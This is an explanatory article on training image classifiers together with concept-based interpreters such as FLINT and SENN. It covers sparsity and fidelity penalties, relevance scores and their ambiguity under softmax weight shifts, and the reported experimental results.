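# Training classifiers jointly with sparse concept layers and fidelity penalties

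## What it means to train a classifier together with its explanation

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a digit, an item of clothing or a species of bird. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in a large number of numerical weights. Nobody can read the reason for a prediction from those weights. One response is to train the network that makes the predictions together with a much smaller model that explains each prediction using a handful of learned patterns, which researchers call concepts. Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) set out a general form of this idea in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* and built a working system based on it, FLINT (Framework to Learn With INTerpretation). The smaller of the two classifiers in their main experiments, used for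 handwritten digits and clothing, has about 800,000 weights. The model that explains it has about 70,000, and its last step is a weighted sum over 25 concepts.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. The commonest such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier with $l$ intermediate layers is then a composition of functions,

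$$f = f_{l+1} \circ f_l \circ \dots \circ f_1,$$

where $f_1$ acts on the pixels and every later function acts on the output of the one before it. The intermediate layers go by the name of hidden layers. Their outputs matter a great deal here, because the explaining model reads them.

*Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows why hidden layers are needed by considering a model that computes a linear score directly from pixels. In such a model, more brightness at a particular pixel must always count towards "dog" or always count against it, yet a photograph of a dog with its brightness inverted still shows a dog. Hidden layers turn the pixels into a different list of numbers, called a representation, on which a linear rule may work, and the final layer applies that rule. The layers need a nonlinear function between them because two purely linear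 layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer.

The final layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns these scores $o_1, \dots, o_q$ into probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{\exp(o_j)}{\sum_k \exp(o_k)}.$$

In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Chicken's score is 1.2 higher than cat's, which makes chicken $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times as probable. This helps with explanation because, if a class score is a sum of separate terms, each term multiplies the odds between two classes by its own factor, and one can see which terms changed the odds most.

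The usual measure of error for training classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$ if the picture shows a chicken and about 2.30 if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The general formula, $-\sum_j p_j \log \hat{y}_j$, accepts any probability distribution $p$ as its target, so the same loss can also bring one model's output closer to another's.

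A loss can include aims besides accuracy by adding a penalty for each, multiplied by a weight, often written $\lambda$, that sets its importance relative to accuracy. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* illustrates this with a model that reads two thermometers placed side by side. Coefficients of (1, 1) and (501, −499) give nearly the same answer when the thermometers agree, but the second pair magnifies any small disagreement about five hundred times. The sum of squared coefficients is 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second, so a penalty on that sum favors the first pair even when $\lambda$ is tiny. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty, and a very large $\lambda$ drives all the coefficients to zero whatever the data. A penalty on the sum of absolute values, the $\ell_1$ penalty, tends to set many numbers to exactly zero, while the squared version only makes them small.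 FLINT and its relatives apply penalties of this kind to concept activations, so that few concepts respond to any one input.

### Explaining afterwards or during training

Most tools for explaining neural networks are post-hoc: someone trains the network for accuracy alone, and a separate procedure then tries to explain its outputs. LIME, a popular example, runs the network on variations of a single input and fits a simple model to the outputs. Other tools compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Post-hoc methods have the advantage of leaving the network unchanged. Critics object to the computation they require, their lack of robustness and, above all, the risk that the explanation doesn't match what the network does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, pointed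 out that these methods produce each explanation without comparing it with those for similar inputs, so two nearly identical inputs can receive contradictory explanations.

By-design methods build the explanation in during training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists several other names for them, including "ante-hoc" and "inherently interpretable". It sorts the methods into five families by what the explanation consists of, one of them based on concepts. It also warns that giving a network a separate part for explicit contributions does not make those contributions meaningful. Without further constraints, the numbers in that part may encode spurious correlations or depend on tangled interactions between features. This warning applies to all by-design methods, which is why the penalties receive so much attention. The other common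 concern is that the constraints will reduce accuracy.

Designers must also choose the unit of explanation. Gradient-based tools usually produce a saliency map, which is a heat map over the pixels. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) repeat the common objection that showing which parts of an image influenced a network's decision does not explain why it decided as it did. A bright patch over a bird's head could mean that the network responds to the colour of the head, the shape of the beak or the sky behind it. A person explaining the same decision would cite the yellow head. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make the same point about tumours, which doctors describe by the ruggedness, irregularity or elongation of tissue, never by individual pixels.

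Concept-level methods therefore explain predictions through a small set of concept functions. Each is a learned function that returns a single number, its activation, which measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input. (The FLINT paper uses the term "attribute function".) One function that FLINT learned from pictures of clothing responds to long sleeves and counts towards the pullover, coat and shirt classes. Together, the concept functions form the concept layer. An explanation can be local, listing the concepts behind one prediction, or global, listing the concepts that usually matter for a whole class.

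### Where the concepts come from

The most direct way to get concepts is to have people label them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks that first predict a list of human-specified concepts and then predict the class from that list alone. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using ten clinical variables, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing, and the other was to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. In the joint version, the training loss is the error on the final answer plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network that isn't trained to match the concepts. Because the final answer depends only on the predicted concepts, a radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur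 can correct that one value and see how the predicted grade changes.

All this requires concept labels for the training data, which in medicine must come from specialists. Much recent work on bottleneck models tries to reduce the amount of human labeling. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), on cancer imaging, uses concept labels for only some patients and, for the rest, relies on prior knowledge of how often each concept occurs in each diagnosis. Labels can also come from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) cites evidence that concepts obtained this way can be substantially worse than those learned from human labels, including in concept accuracy.

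FLINT and its relatives are trained on inputs and class labels without concept labels, so the concepts have to emerge from the design of the loss. De Santis and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that in some domains nobody has annotated the concepts and language models lack the knowledge to replace annotators. However, the learned concepts have no names and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Koh and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could recover the radiologists' ten variables from networks trained on knee x-rays without those labels. The root mean square error was 0.68 for both an ordinary network and a self-explaining network of the kind Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had proposed, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On knee x-rays, then, learning concepts without labels brought the network no closer to the specialists' concepts, although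 the learned concepts might still have been good descriptions of what that network used.

Many different sets of concepts may also fit equally well, a problem that human concept labels largely remove. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare bottleneck models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a hidden layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They argue that both find directions in the space of hidden-layer outputs and combine them with non-negative weights, differing only in how they select the directions. A bottleneck model uses human labels to select them. In a sparse autoencoder, small changes to the dictionary size, the sparsity setting or the random starting point can lead to very different dictionaries that reconstruct the data about as well. Their evidence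 concerns sparse autoencoders rather than FLINT, which has class labels to narrow the choice, but a class label doesn't specify how to divide "pullover" into parts.

Joint training also differs from post-hoc concept extraction in its timing. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformers (the type of network behind most language models), follows the usual post-hoc order. It records the hidden-layer outputs of a finished model, learns patterns in them, gives the patterns human-readable labels, and estimates how much each one contributes to the predictions. Joint training learns the patterns and weighs their contributions while the classifier is being trained, but the patterns are still labeled afterwards.

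### One problem, two models

Parekh and colleagues call their version of the task Supervised Learning with Interpretation. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the training set and $\mathcal{F}$ the set of networks under consideration. The predictor $f$ is the network whose predictions need explaining. The interpreter $g$ is the concept layer together with a linear output, and it makes its own prediction from the concepts. The task is to solve

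$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F},\; g \in \mathcal{G}_f} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f, \mathcal{S}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(f, g, \mathcal{S}).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy of the predictor on the class labels. The second measures how poorly $g$ interprets $f$, and in FLINT it is a weighted sum of penalties. The subscript in $\mathcal{G}_f$ restricts the choice to interpreters that depend on $f$. In FLINT, the concept functions take the outputs of chosen hidden layers of $f$ as their input. The two models therefore share those layers, so lowering the interpretation loss during training also changes the predictor, moving it towards hidden layers that a few concepts can summarise. Post-hoc explanation is the special case in which a finished network $\hat{f}$ is frozen. The first term is then constant, and training only minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(\hat{f}, g, \mathcal{S})$ over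 $g$.

Parekh and colleagues use two models because they see prediction and interpretation as distinct but closely related tasks. Prediction means getting the label right, while interpretation means describing, in terms a person can follow, the properties of the input that led to the label. The two tasks are judged by different standards and may suit different kinds of function. A single self-explaining network has to meet both standards, and any restriction that makes it readable also limits what it can compute. With two models, the restrictions can apply to the interpreter alone, so the predictor can remain an unrestricted deep network. The models share hidden layers to keep the interpreter tied to the predictor.

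This arrangement has a drawback, which follows from an observation by Koh and colleagues. If the concepts and the final answer both branch off from the same hidden layers, with no path from the concepts to the answer, editing a concept does not change the answer. FLINT's predictor $f$ and interpreter $g$ are related in this way, so changing a concept activation may change $g$'s prediction but not $f$'s. Parekh and colleagues offer an interpretation only where the two models agree on the class, and suggest treating a disagreement as a possible reason to doubt the prediction. They also acknowledge that complete faithfulness is impossible while the two models differ in their last part. They add that anyone who puts faithfulness first can discard the end of the predictor and let the interpreter make the decisions. The result is again a single model, but one whose hidden layers were shaped partly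 by an unrestricted predictor.

Parekh and colleagues note that the field has no agreed list of requirements for the interpretation loss, but three recur in nearly all of these systems. Output fidelity means that the concepts suffice to reproduce the prediction (in FLINT, the prediction of $f$). Input fidelity means that the concept activations retain enough information to rebuild the input. Sparsity means that only a few concepts are active for any one input.

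Each demand has a trivial solution on its own. Concepts that merely copy the class scores satisfy output fidelity perfectly but explain nothing. A dense code in which every concept is active for every input can reconstruct the input very well, and a layer that always outputs zero is perfectly sparse. The hope is that no trivial solution satisfies all three demands together. But none of them requires the concepts to be understandable to people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola did include this requirement, which they called grounding, but they addressed it after training, by showing the training examples that activate each concept most strongly.

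The self-explaining neural network, SENN (2018), started this line of work. Its output is a weighted sum of learned concepts, with weights that change from input to input. FLINT, first released in 2020 and published in 2021, separated the predictor from the interpreter and used the same weights for every input. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, by Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024, published in 2025), introduced VisCoIN, which connects the concepts to a pretrained image generator so that people can see what each one stands for. The Learnable Concept-Based Model, LCBM, of De Santis and colleagues (2025) gives each concept a vector as well as a single number, and returns to weights that vary with the input. VisCoIN and LCBM both start from a pretrained network that they keep frozen, and in both the concept-based model makes the final prediction.

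## The concept layer and its fixed linear output

In FLINT, a small network turns the outputs of chosen hidden layers into concept activations. A single weight matrix, the same for every input, then turns these activations into class scores. The explanations come from this last step, which also causes the main difficulty in interpreting them.

### From hidden layers to class scores

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, such as dog, truck and ship. Each picture measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it enters the predictor as 3,072 numbers. The predictor is a version of ResNet18, a widely used image network made up mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input and record how strongly each filter responds at each position. ResNet18 groups most of these layers into eight blocks, and for CIFAR-10 Parekh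 and colleagues read the outputs of the sixth and seventh.

In general, the designer picks a set $\mathcal{I}$ of hidden layers, usually late ones, and joins their outputs into one long vector $f_{\mathcal{I}}(x)$. A shallow network $\Psi$, about three layers deep, maps this vector to $J$ non-negative numbers, the concept activations:

$$\Phi(x) = \Psi(f_{\mathcal{I}}(x)) = (\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_J(x)), \qquad \phi_j(x) \ge 0.$$

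For CIFAR-10, $J$ is 36. Each $\phi_j$ is still a function of the original picture, because the hidden layers are, so one can look for the pictures that activate a concept most. In the ResNet version, the interpreter's own parts have about 530,000 weights, compared with 11 million in the predictor.

The interpreter's prediction is

$$g(x) = \text{softmax}(W^\top \Phi(x)),$$

where $W$ has one row per concept and one column per class, or 360 weights for CIFAR-10. The score of class $c$ is therefore the sum $\sum_j w_{j,c}\,\phi_j(x)$. Parekh and colleagues note that another readable model, such as a decision tree, could replace this linear step.

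Non-negative activations and fixed weights make the sum easier to interpret. A concept is either absent or present to some degree, so if its weight for "truck" is positive, it never counts against "truck" in any picture. SENN lacks this guarantee because its weights change with the input.

### Relevance, local and global

To explain a prediction, FLINT measures how much each concept adds to the score of the predicted class $\hat{y}$. The contribution of concept $j$ is its activation times its weight, and its relevance is that contribution divided by the largest one in absolute value:

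$$a_j(x) = w_{j,\hat{y}}\,\phi_j(x), \qquad r_j(x) = \frac{a_j(x)}{\max_i |a_i(x)|}.$$

The local interpretation of an input is the set of concepts whose relevance exceeds a threshold $1/\tau$, with $\tau > 1$. For example, $\tau = 5$ gives a threshold of 0.2.

Suppose an interpreter has three concepts and two classes, A and B, and an input produces the activations (2.0, 0.5, 0). The weights are (1.5, −0.8, 2.0) for class A and (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) for class B. The scores are then

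$$s_A = 2.0 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.8) + 0 \times 2.0 = 2.6,$$
$$s_B = 2.0 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1.0 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15, so the interpreter predicts A. Concepts 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3.0, −0.4 and 0 to A's score, which gives them relevances of 1, −0.13 and 0. Concept 3 has the largest weight for A but zero relevance, because it is inactive. At a threshold of 0.2, the local interpretation consists of concept 1 alone.

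Dividing by the largest contribution removes all information about the prediction's confidence. If all three activations were a tenth as large, the relevances would be the same, but A's probability would fall to 0.54. The most important concept has a relevance of 1 or −1 in every explanation, even when two classes are nearly tied.

The definition of a local interpretation also does not match the measure of its length. The definition uses signed relevance, so it leaves out concepts that count against the predicted class. Parekh and colleagues measure conciseness by counting every concept whose absolute relevance passes the threshold. A concept with a relevance of −0.9 would add one to the count without appearing in the explanation, and the reader would not learn that there was strong evidence against the interpreter's answer.

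A global interpretation describes whole classes. The global relevance of concept $j$ for class $c$ is its average relevance over the $n$ training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the model assigns to that class:

$$R_j(c) = \frac{r_j(x_1) + \dots + r_j(x_n)}{n}.$$

The global interpretation is the set of all pairs of a class and a concept whose global relevance exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, Parekh and colleagues found 32 of 360 possible pairs on CIFAR-10, 24 of 240 on ten classes of sketches from QuickDraw, and 14 of 250 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The 14 MNIST pairs can include at most 14 of the 25 concepts, so at least 11 concepts played no part in the global interpretation of any digit.

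Positive and negative relevances cannot cancel in this average, because each weight has a fixed sign and activations are never negative. But the average combines how often a concept matters with how much it matters. A concept with a global relevance of 0.2 may dominate a fifth of the inputs or contribute a little to all of them. For the digit one in MNIST, one of the concepts that matter responds to vertical strokes and another to diagonal strokes. If half the ones were upright and half slanted, and each image activated only the matching stroke concept, both concepts would score about 0.5, although each would be the leading concept for its half.

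### Why relevance is not unique

A more serious weakness is that a concept's relevance can change even when the model's predictions do not. Parekh and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from their formulas. Adding the same number $k$ to the weight of concept $j$ in every class adds $k\,\phi_j(x)$ to every class score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities do not change for any input. FLINT's training loss does not change either, because $W$ enters it only through the softmax output. But the contribution of concept $j$ becomes $(w_{j,\hat{y}} + k)\,\phi_j(x)$, so its relevance changes.

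In the example, adding 6 to both of concept 2's weights raises A's score to 5.6 and B's to 3.9. The difference remains 1.7 and the probabilities remain 0.85 and 0.15, but concept 2's relevance for A changes from −0.13 to 0.87.

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original weights for A and B | 1.5 and 0.2 | −0.8 and 1.0 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| Relevance for A | 1 | −0.13 | 0 |
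| Weights after the shift | 1.5 and 0.2 | 5.2 and 7.0 | 2.0 and 0.5 |
| Relevance for A after the shift | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Contribution to A's lead over B, before and after | 2.6 | −0.9 | 0 |

In both versions of the model, setting concept 2's activation to zero raises A's probability from 0.85 to 0.93, so concept 2 is evidence for B. A reader of the shifted model would wrongly conclude that concept 2 was almost as important a reason for choosing A as concept 1.

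The number $k$ can differ from concept to concept. For any one class, the right shifts can give the active concepts any desired relevances without changing any prediction. This is impossible for all classes at once, because the shifts cannot alter the differences between classes. At a threshold of 0.2, the shift in the example raises the number of relevant concepts from one to two, so two interpreters that make identical predictions from identical activations can have different conciseness scores.

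An inactive concept still has zero relevance whatever the shift. Relevance also stays the same when a concept's activations double and its weights halve, because it depends only on their product. This makes relevance safer to interpret than the weights alone.

Other explanation methods have the same problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, studied saliency maps that use the gradient of one class score with respect to the pixels. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the classifier's probabilities unchanged but can change those gradients arbitrarily. They concluded that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own". The shift in FLINT is a special case in which the added function is $k\,\phi_j(x)$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What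 is Best?* (2023) similarly notes that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different gradients before the softmax.

How much this matters in practice depends on the trained weights. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved in *Neural Mechanics* that, under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the sum of the weights from one input of a softmax layer to all the classes stays constant throughout training. In FLINT each concept is one such input. Training usually starts from small random weights centred on zero, so under these conditions a concept's average weight across the classes would stay near zero, and a shift as large as 6 would not arise. Relevance would then be close to a comparison between the predicted class and the average class, which is reasonable to report.

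Real training need not obey this rule. Kunin and colleagues show that its finite steps and other features can break such conservation laws. FLINT's optimiser, Adam, also scales the step for each weight separately, so the sum can drift, and no term in the loss corrects it. Anyone with access to $W$ can check by averaging each concept's weights across the classes. If the averages are far from zero, the published relevances are unreliable. A squared penalty on $W$ during training would also fix the problem, because among all the equivalent shifts, the penalty is smallest for the one whose average is zero.

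### Comparing classes

A better question for a linear softmax output is why the model chose A over B. The answer uses differences between weights:

$$s_A(x) - s_B(x) = \sum_j \phi_j(x)\,(w_{j,A} - w_{j,B}).$$

Any number added to both weights cancels, so the terms in the example are 2.6, −0.9 and 0 both before and after the shift. They add up to A's lead of 1.7. These terms mean that concept 1 multiplies the odds of A against B by about 13.5 and concept 2 multiplies them by about 0.41. Dividing by the largest term, as in FLINT's formula, gives concept 2 a score of −0.35. The original relevance of −0.13 therefore understated concept 2's evidence against A even without any artificial shift.

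Statisticians have long dealt with the same ambiguity in softmax regression. Fuetterer, Nalenz and colleagues (2025) explain in *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* that one can choose a reference class and rewrite the coefficients of every other class as differences from it. They also describe an earlier penalty by Nibbering and Hastie on the differences between classes.

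Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, applied the comparison to learned visual concepts. Their post-hoc method takes a trained ResNet50 classifier, extracts ten concepts for a class from the layer just before the output, and uses integrated gradients to divide the score difference between two classes among those concepts. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from "no concepts present" to the actual activations. For a linear output such as FLINT's, this gives exactly the terms in the formula above.

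One of their examples compares the beagle with the English foxhound, a breed that the classifier often confuses with it. Several concepts that raised the beagle score also raised the foxhound score, so much of their effect cancelled. These concepts seemed to represent evidence of a hound or dog in general. One of the beagle concepts even favoured the foxhound. More of the same concepts favoured the beagle when the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with the beagle less often. Ordinary importance scores for "beagle" cannot show this difference because they do not depend on the alternative.

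Visser and colleagues also tested 202 pairs of classes by removing two concepts at a time. Removing concepts with high contrastive scores moved the score difference further in the expected direction than removing random ones. Contrastive scores improved most clearly on ordinary class-wise importance for concepts that favoured the rival class. Visser and colleagues caution against relying on the exact size of their scores, because their ten concepts only approximate the layer's output. This caution doesn't apply to FLINT's interpreter, whose scores are exact sums over its concepts, though the sums describe $g$ and not the predictor $f$.

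The price of a comparison is that someone has to choose the rival class. FLINT's long-sleeve concept would largely drop out of "why a pullover and not a coat?" and stay in "why a pullover and not trousers?" The class with the second-highest score is an obvious choice when the model hesitates between two. To cover all the classes at once, one can explain the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the score. Its sensitivity to concept $j$ is

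$$w_{j,\hat{y}} - \sum_c p_c\, w_{j,c},$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. This compares the predicted class with an average of all classes that gives more weight to the likelier ones, and common shifts cancel here as well. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) describes the same advantage for saliency maps: gradients taken from the softmax output give a weighted comparison between classes, while gradients taken from the raw score do not. The review also points out that the original work judged its maps by class probability, a measure on which a contrastive method could be expected to do well.

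The raw score may still be useful for describing what is typical of a class. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why gradients of single class scores look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They proposed that the scores also roughly model what inputs of each class look like, and in their experiments, strengthening this property made the gradients more structured. If the same holds for FLINT, relevance would describe what is typical of a pullover, including features it shares with coats. Nobody appears to have tested this for concept layers.

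### Which hidden layers to read

The choice of hidden layers determines how much of the predictor's computation comes before the concepts. For images of digits and clothing, Parekh and colleagues used a small predictor based on the older LeNet design and took the output of its final convolutional layer. The same choice failed with ResNet18. When they used the output of the last block, only one concept activated for each image and each concept activated for a single class, so the concepts merely relabelled the classes. They switched to the earlier sixth and seventh blocks, partly because other ways of avoiding this failure were much harder to tune.

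They also trained three versions on QuickDraw that each read a single layer, with all other settings the same. Fidelity here is the share of drawings for which the interpreter and the predictor output the same class.

| Layer read | Predictor accuracy | Fidelity | Reconstruction error | Concepts with relevance above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th convolutional | 85.2% | 78.0% | 0.074 | 1.87 |
| 13th convolutional | 85.6% | 85.6% | 0.073 | 1.91 |
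| 16th convolutional | 86.5% | 96.0% | 0.081 | 1.56 |

The predictor's accuracy barely depends on which layers the interpreter reads. The same network trained without an interpreter averaged 85.3%. Fidelity depends on the choice heavily, probably because reading an earlier layer leaves the interpreter more of the network's computation to match. A standard ResNet18 has 17 convolutional layers on its main path. After the 9th, eight remain, and the interpreter has to match their effect with a network of about three layers. After the 16th, only one remains. Since FLINT explains only the inputs on which the two models agree, reading the 9th layer would leave 22% of the drawings without an explanation.

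However, the 16th layer is not clearly the best choice. Its concepts reconstruct the drawing least accurately, and fewer of them matter for each input. Parekh and colleagues treat the smaller number as a sign of more abstract concepts. One would also expect fewer as concepts turn into class labels, because a layer near the output needs fewer details that do not affect the class. The default version, which reads the sixth and seventh blocks together, reached 90.8% fidelity.

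They advise starting near the output and moving to an earlier layer if the concepts become trivial. The warning signs are a high reconstruction error and activations concentrated almost entirely on one concept. They list the need for experience with network architectures as a limitation of the method.

### How many concepts to allow

The number of concepts, $J$, is also set by hand. Parekh and colleagues varied $J$ on MNIST and QuickDraw, each with ten classes in their experiments, and again kept the other settings fixed.

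| Dataset | $J$ | Fidelity | Reconstruction error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 87.4% | 0.058 |
| MNIST | 8 | 97.5% | 0.053 |
| MNIST | 25 | 98.8% | 0.029 |
| QuickDraw | 4 | 19.5% | 0.094 |
| QuickDraw | 8 | 57.6% | 0.079 |
| QuickDraw | 24 | 90.8% | 0.069 |

With four concepts, the explanations also became hard to understand. On MNIST, each concept was relevant to many digits. Parekh and colleagues generated pictures to show what each concept responds to, and these jumbled different patterns together.

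Four concepts that each stand for one class can identify only four classes, so ten classes require combinations. If each concept is either on or off, there are four ways to switch on one and six ways to switch on two, which gives exactly ten combinations. Each concept is then on for four classes, once alone and three times in a pair. Those four digits may have no stroke in common, so the concept function may have to respond to one pattern in a 3 and an unrelated one in a 7. The decoder, the network that rebuilds the input from the activations, makes this mixing more likely, because the four activations must also carry everything it needs to redraw the digit.

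A concept can be shared between classes and still be easy to understand. The long-sleeve concept serves three classes, and the sleeves look much alike in all of them. Sharing becomes a problem when one concept has to cover patterns that have little in common.

The 19.5% on QuickDraw is low for another reason as well, I would guess from the settings alone.

A linear output can, in principle, tell ten classes apart using only four non-negative numbers. But the QuickDraw loss weights reconstruction at 5.0 and agreement with the predictor at 0.1, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 on MNIST. When both tasks share only four numbers, those weights favour reconstructing the sketch over classifying it. Different weights might have produced a better four-concept interpreter, though probably not a more readable one.

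To choose $J$, Parekh and colleagues suggest estimating fidelity on held-out parts of the training set and stopping at the smallest $J$ beyond which the gains drop sharply. On MNIST this would mean about 8 concepts, since going from 8 to 25 raises fidelity by only 1.3 percentage points. But the reconstruction error nearly halves over the same range, so a designer who cares about input fidelity might still prefer 25. On QuickDraw, fidelity rises by 33 points between 8 and 24 concepts, so 24 is clearly the better choice under this rule.

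There is no comparable test for an upper limit on the number of concepts. The sparsity penalties may leave most of a large concept layer unused, as on MNIST, but a person may still have too many pairs of classes and concepts to inspect. Parekh and colleagues let users set the limit according to how many pairs they are willing to inspect and how much fidelity they want. Their larger experiments used 72 concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 180 for 200 bird species. With fewer concepts than classes, some classes have to share concepts, such as a yellow head that several bird species have.

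## Linear outputs whose weights change with the input

FLINT's fixed weight matrix makes the interpreter easy to read but limits what it can compute. A blue background might be strong evidence for a ship when the image also contains a hull and weak evidence when it contains antlers, but a fixed weight is the same in both cases. SENN and LCBM keep the weighted sum but let its weights depend on the image.

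### From linear regression to SENN

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with ordinary linear regression, $f(x) = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i$. They gave three reasons why people can read such a model: each input is something that someone measured, each coefficient has a sign and a size, and the contributions simply add up. They then made the model more flexible while trying to keep these properties. A neural network computes the coefficients from the input, and learned concepts $h_i(x)$ replace the raw inputs. This gives

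$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x).$$

For classification, each concept has one weight per class, and the explanation lists the concept activations with their weights for the predicted class. The definition of SENN also allows other ways of combining the terms, but all the experiments used the plain sum.

Most of the model's capacity is in $\theta$, the network that computes the weights. In the CIFAR-10 version, this network has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, while the network that computes the concepts has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.

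Without a further constraint, the linear form would restrict neither the function nor its explanation. For any function $F$, however complicated, and any concept $h_1$ that is never zero, setting $\theta_1(x) = F(x)/h_1(x)$ and all the other weights to zero makes the sum equal $F(x)$ for every input. Every explanation then attributes the whole result to concept 1, whatever that concept is. The weights are arbitrary even for a single input. If two concepts have activations of 2 and 1 and the score is 3, the weights could be (1.5, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1), and each pair explains the same score differently.

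### The stability penalty

In linear regression, a coefficient is also a rate of change: it gives the effect on the output of a small increase in the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted SENN's weights to keep this meaning at least locally, so they required the weights to change slowly compared with the concepts. Around every input $x_0$ there should be a neighbourhood and a constant $L$ such that

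$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\, \|h(x) - h(x_0)\|.$$

This condition is hard to enforce directly, so they derived a substitute from the chain rule. If the weights were constant, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels would be $\theta^\top J_x^h$, where the Jacobian $J_x^h$ records how much each concept changes when each pixel changes. The penalty measures how far the actual gradient departs from this:

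$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\| \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^\top J_x^h(x) \right\|.$$

The training loss is the sum of the classification error, $\lambda \mathcal{L}_\theta$, and a concept-learning term that penalizes poor reconstruction of the input. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) uses the same three-part loss to train a model that allocates network resources.

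Applying the product rule to $f$ shows what the penalty controls. The gradient of $\sum_i \theta_i h_i$ has one part that comes from changes in the concepts and another that comes from changes in the weights. The first part is exactly $\theta^\top J_x^h$, so the subtraction leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \Big\| \sum_i h_i(x)\, \nabla_x \theta_i(x) \Big\|.$$

The penalty is zero when the weights are constant, so *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) treats it as a measure of how far SENN is from a linear model. *CoxSE* (2024), which adapts SENN to survival analysis (predicting the time until an event such as death), explains that the model becomes linear as the penalty grows very strong, with the most stable explanations and the least flexibility.

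However, the penalty can be zero even when the weights change. Suppose that two concepts have the same activation $a(x)$ throughout some region. As the picture changes, their weights can shift gradually from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 while their sum stays at 4, so the score is always $4a$. The two weight gradients cancel and the penalty stays at zero, although the main concept in the explanation has changed. A low penalty therefore limits the combined effect of the weight changes on the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the individual weights are stable.

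The softmax ambiguity in FLINT's relevances also affects SENN, where the shift in a concept's weights can differ from image to image.

### Accuracy and stability in the original tests

On MNIST, SENN's accuracy ranged from 99.11% with no stability penalty to 98.7% with the strongest one tried. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par with other networks of its size. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with risk scores from a proprietary algorithm, SENN predicted the scores with 82.02% accuracy, against 78.54% for logistic regression. The COMPAS model used the raw features as its concepts, so this gain came only from letting the weights vary with the input.

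To test stability, they searched the neighbourhood of each input for the point that maximised

$$\frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}.$$

A low maximum means that the weights change little relative to the concepts. For explanation methods that work on raw inputs, $x$ replaces $h(x)$ in the denominator. SENN was considerably more stable than LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods, even though its search for bad cases was more thorough and a more thorough search finds worse cases. The search could follow gradients for SENN, but was limited to 40 trials per search for LIME and 200 for the other methods.

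On COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset, stronger penalties made the explanations more stable but lowered accuracy somewhat, though a moderate penalty often raised it. In one COMPAS example, two people had identical records except for the variable marking them as African American. The model trained with the penalty produced much the same explanation for both predictions, while the model trained without it was less consistent.

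Only the weights appear in the ratio's numerator, so a small change to the picture that completely altered the concepts but left the weights unchanged would still score zero, the best possible result.

### An attack through the concepts

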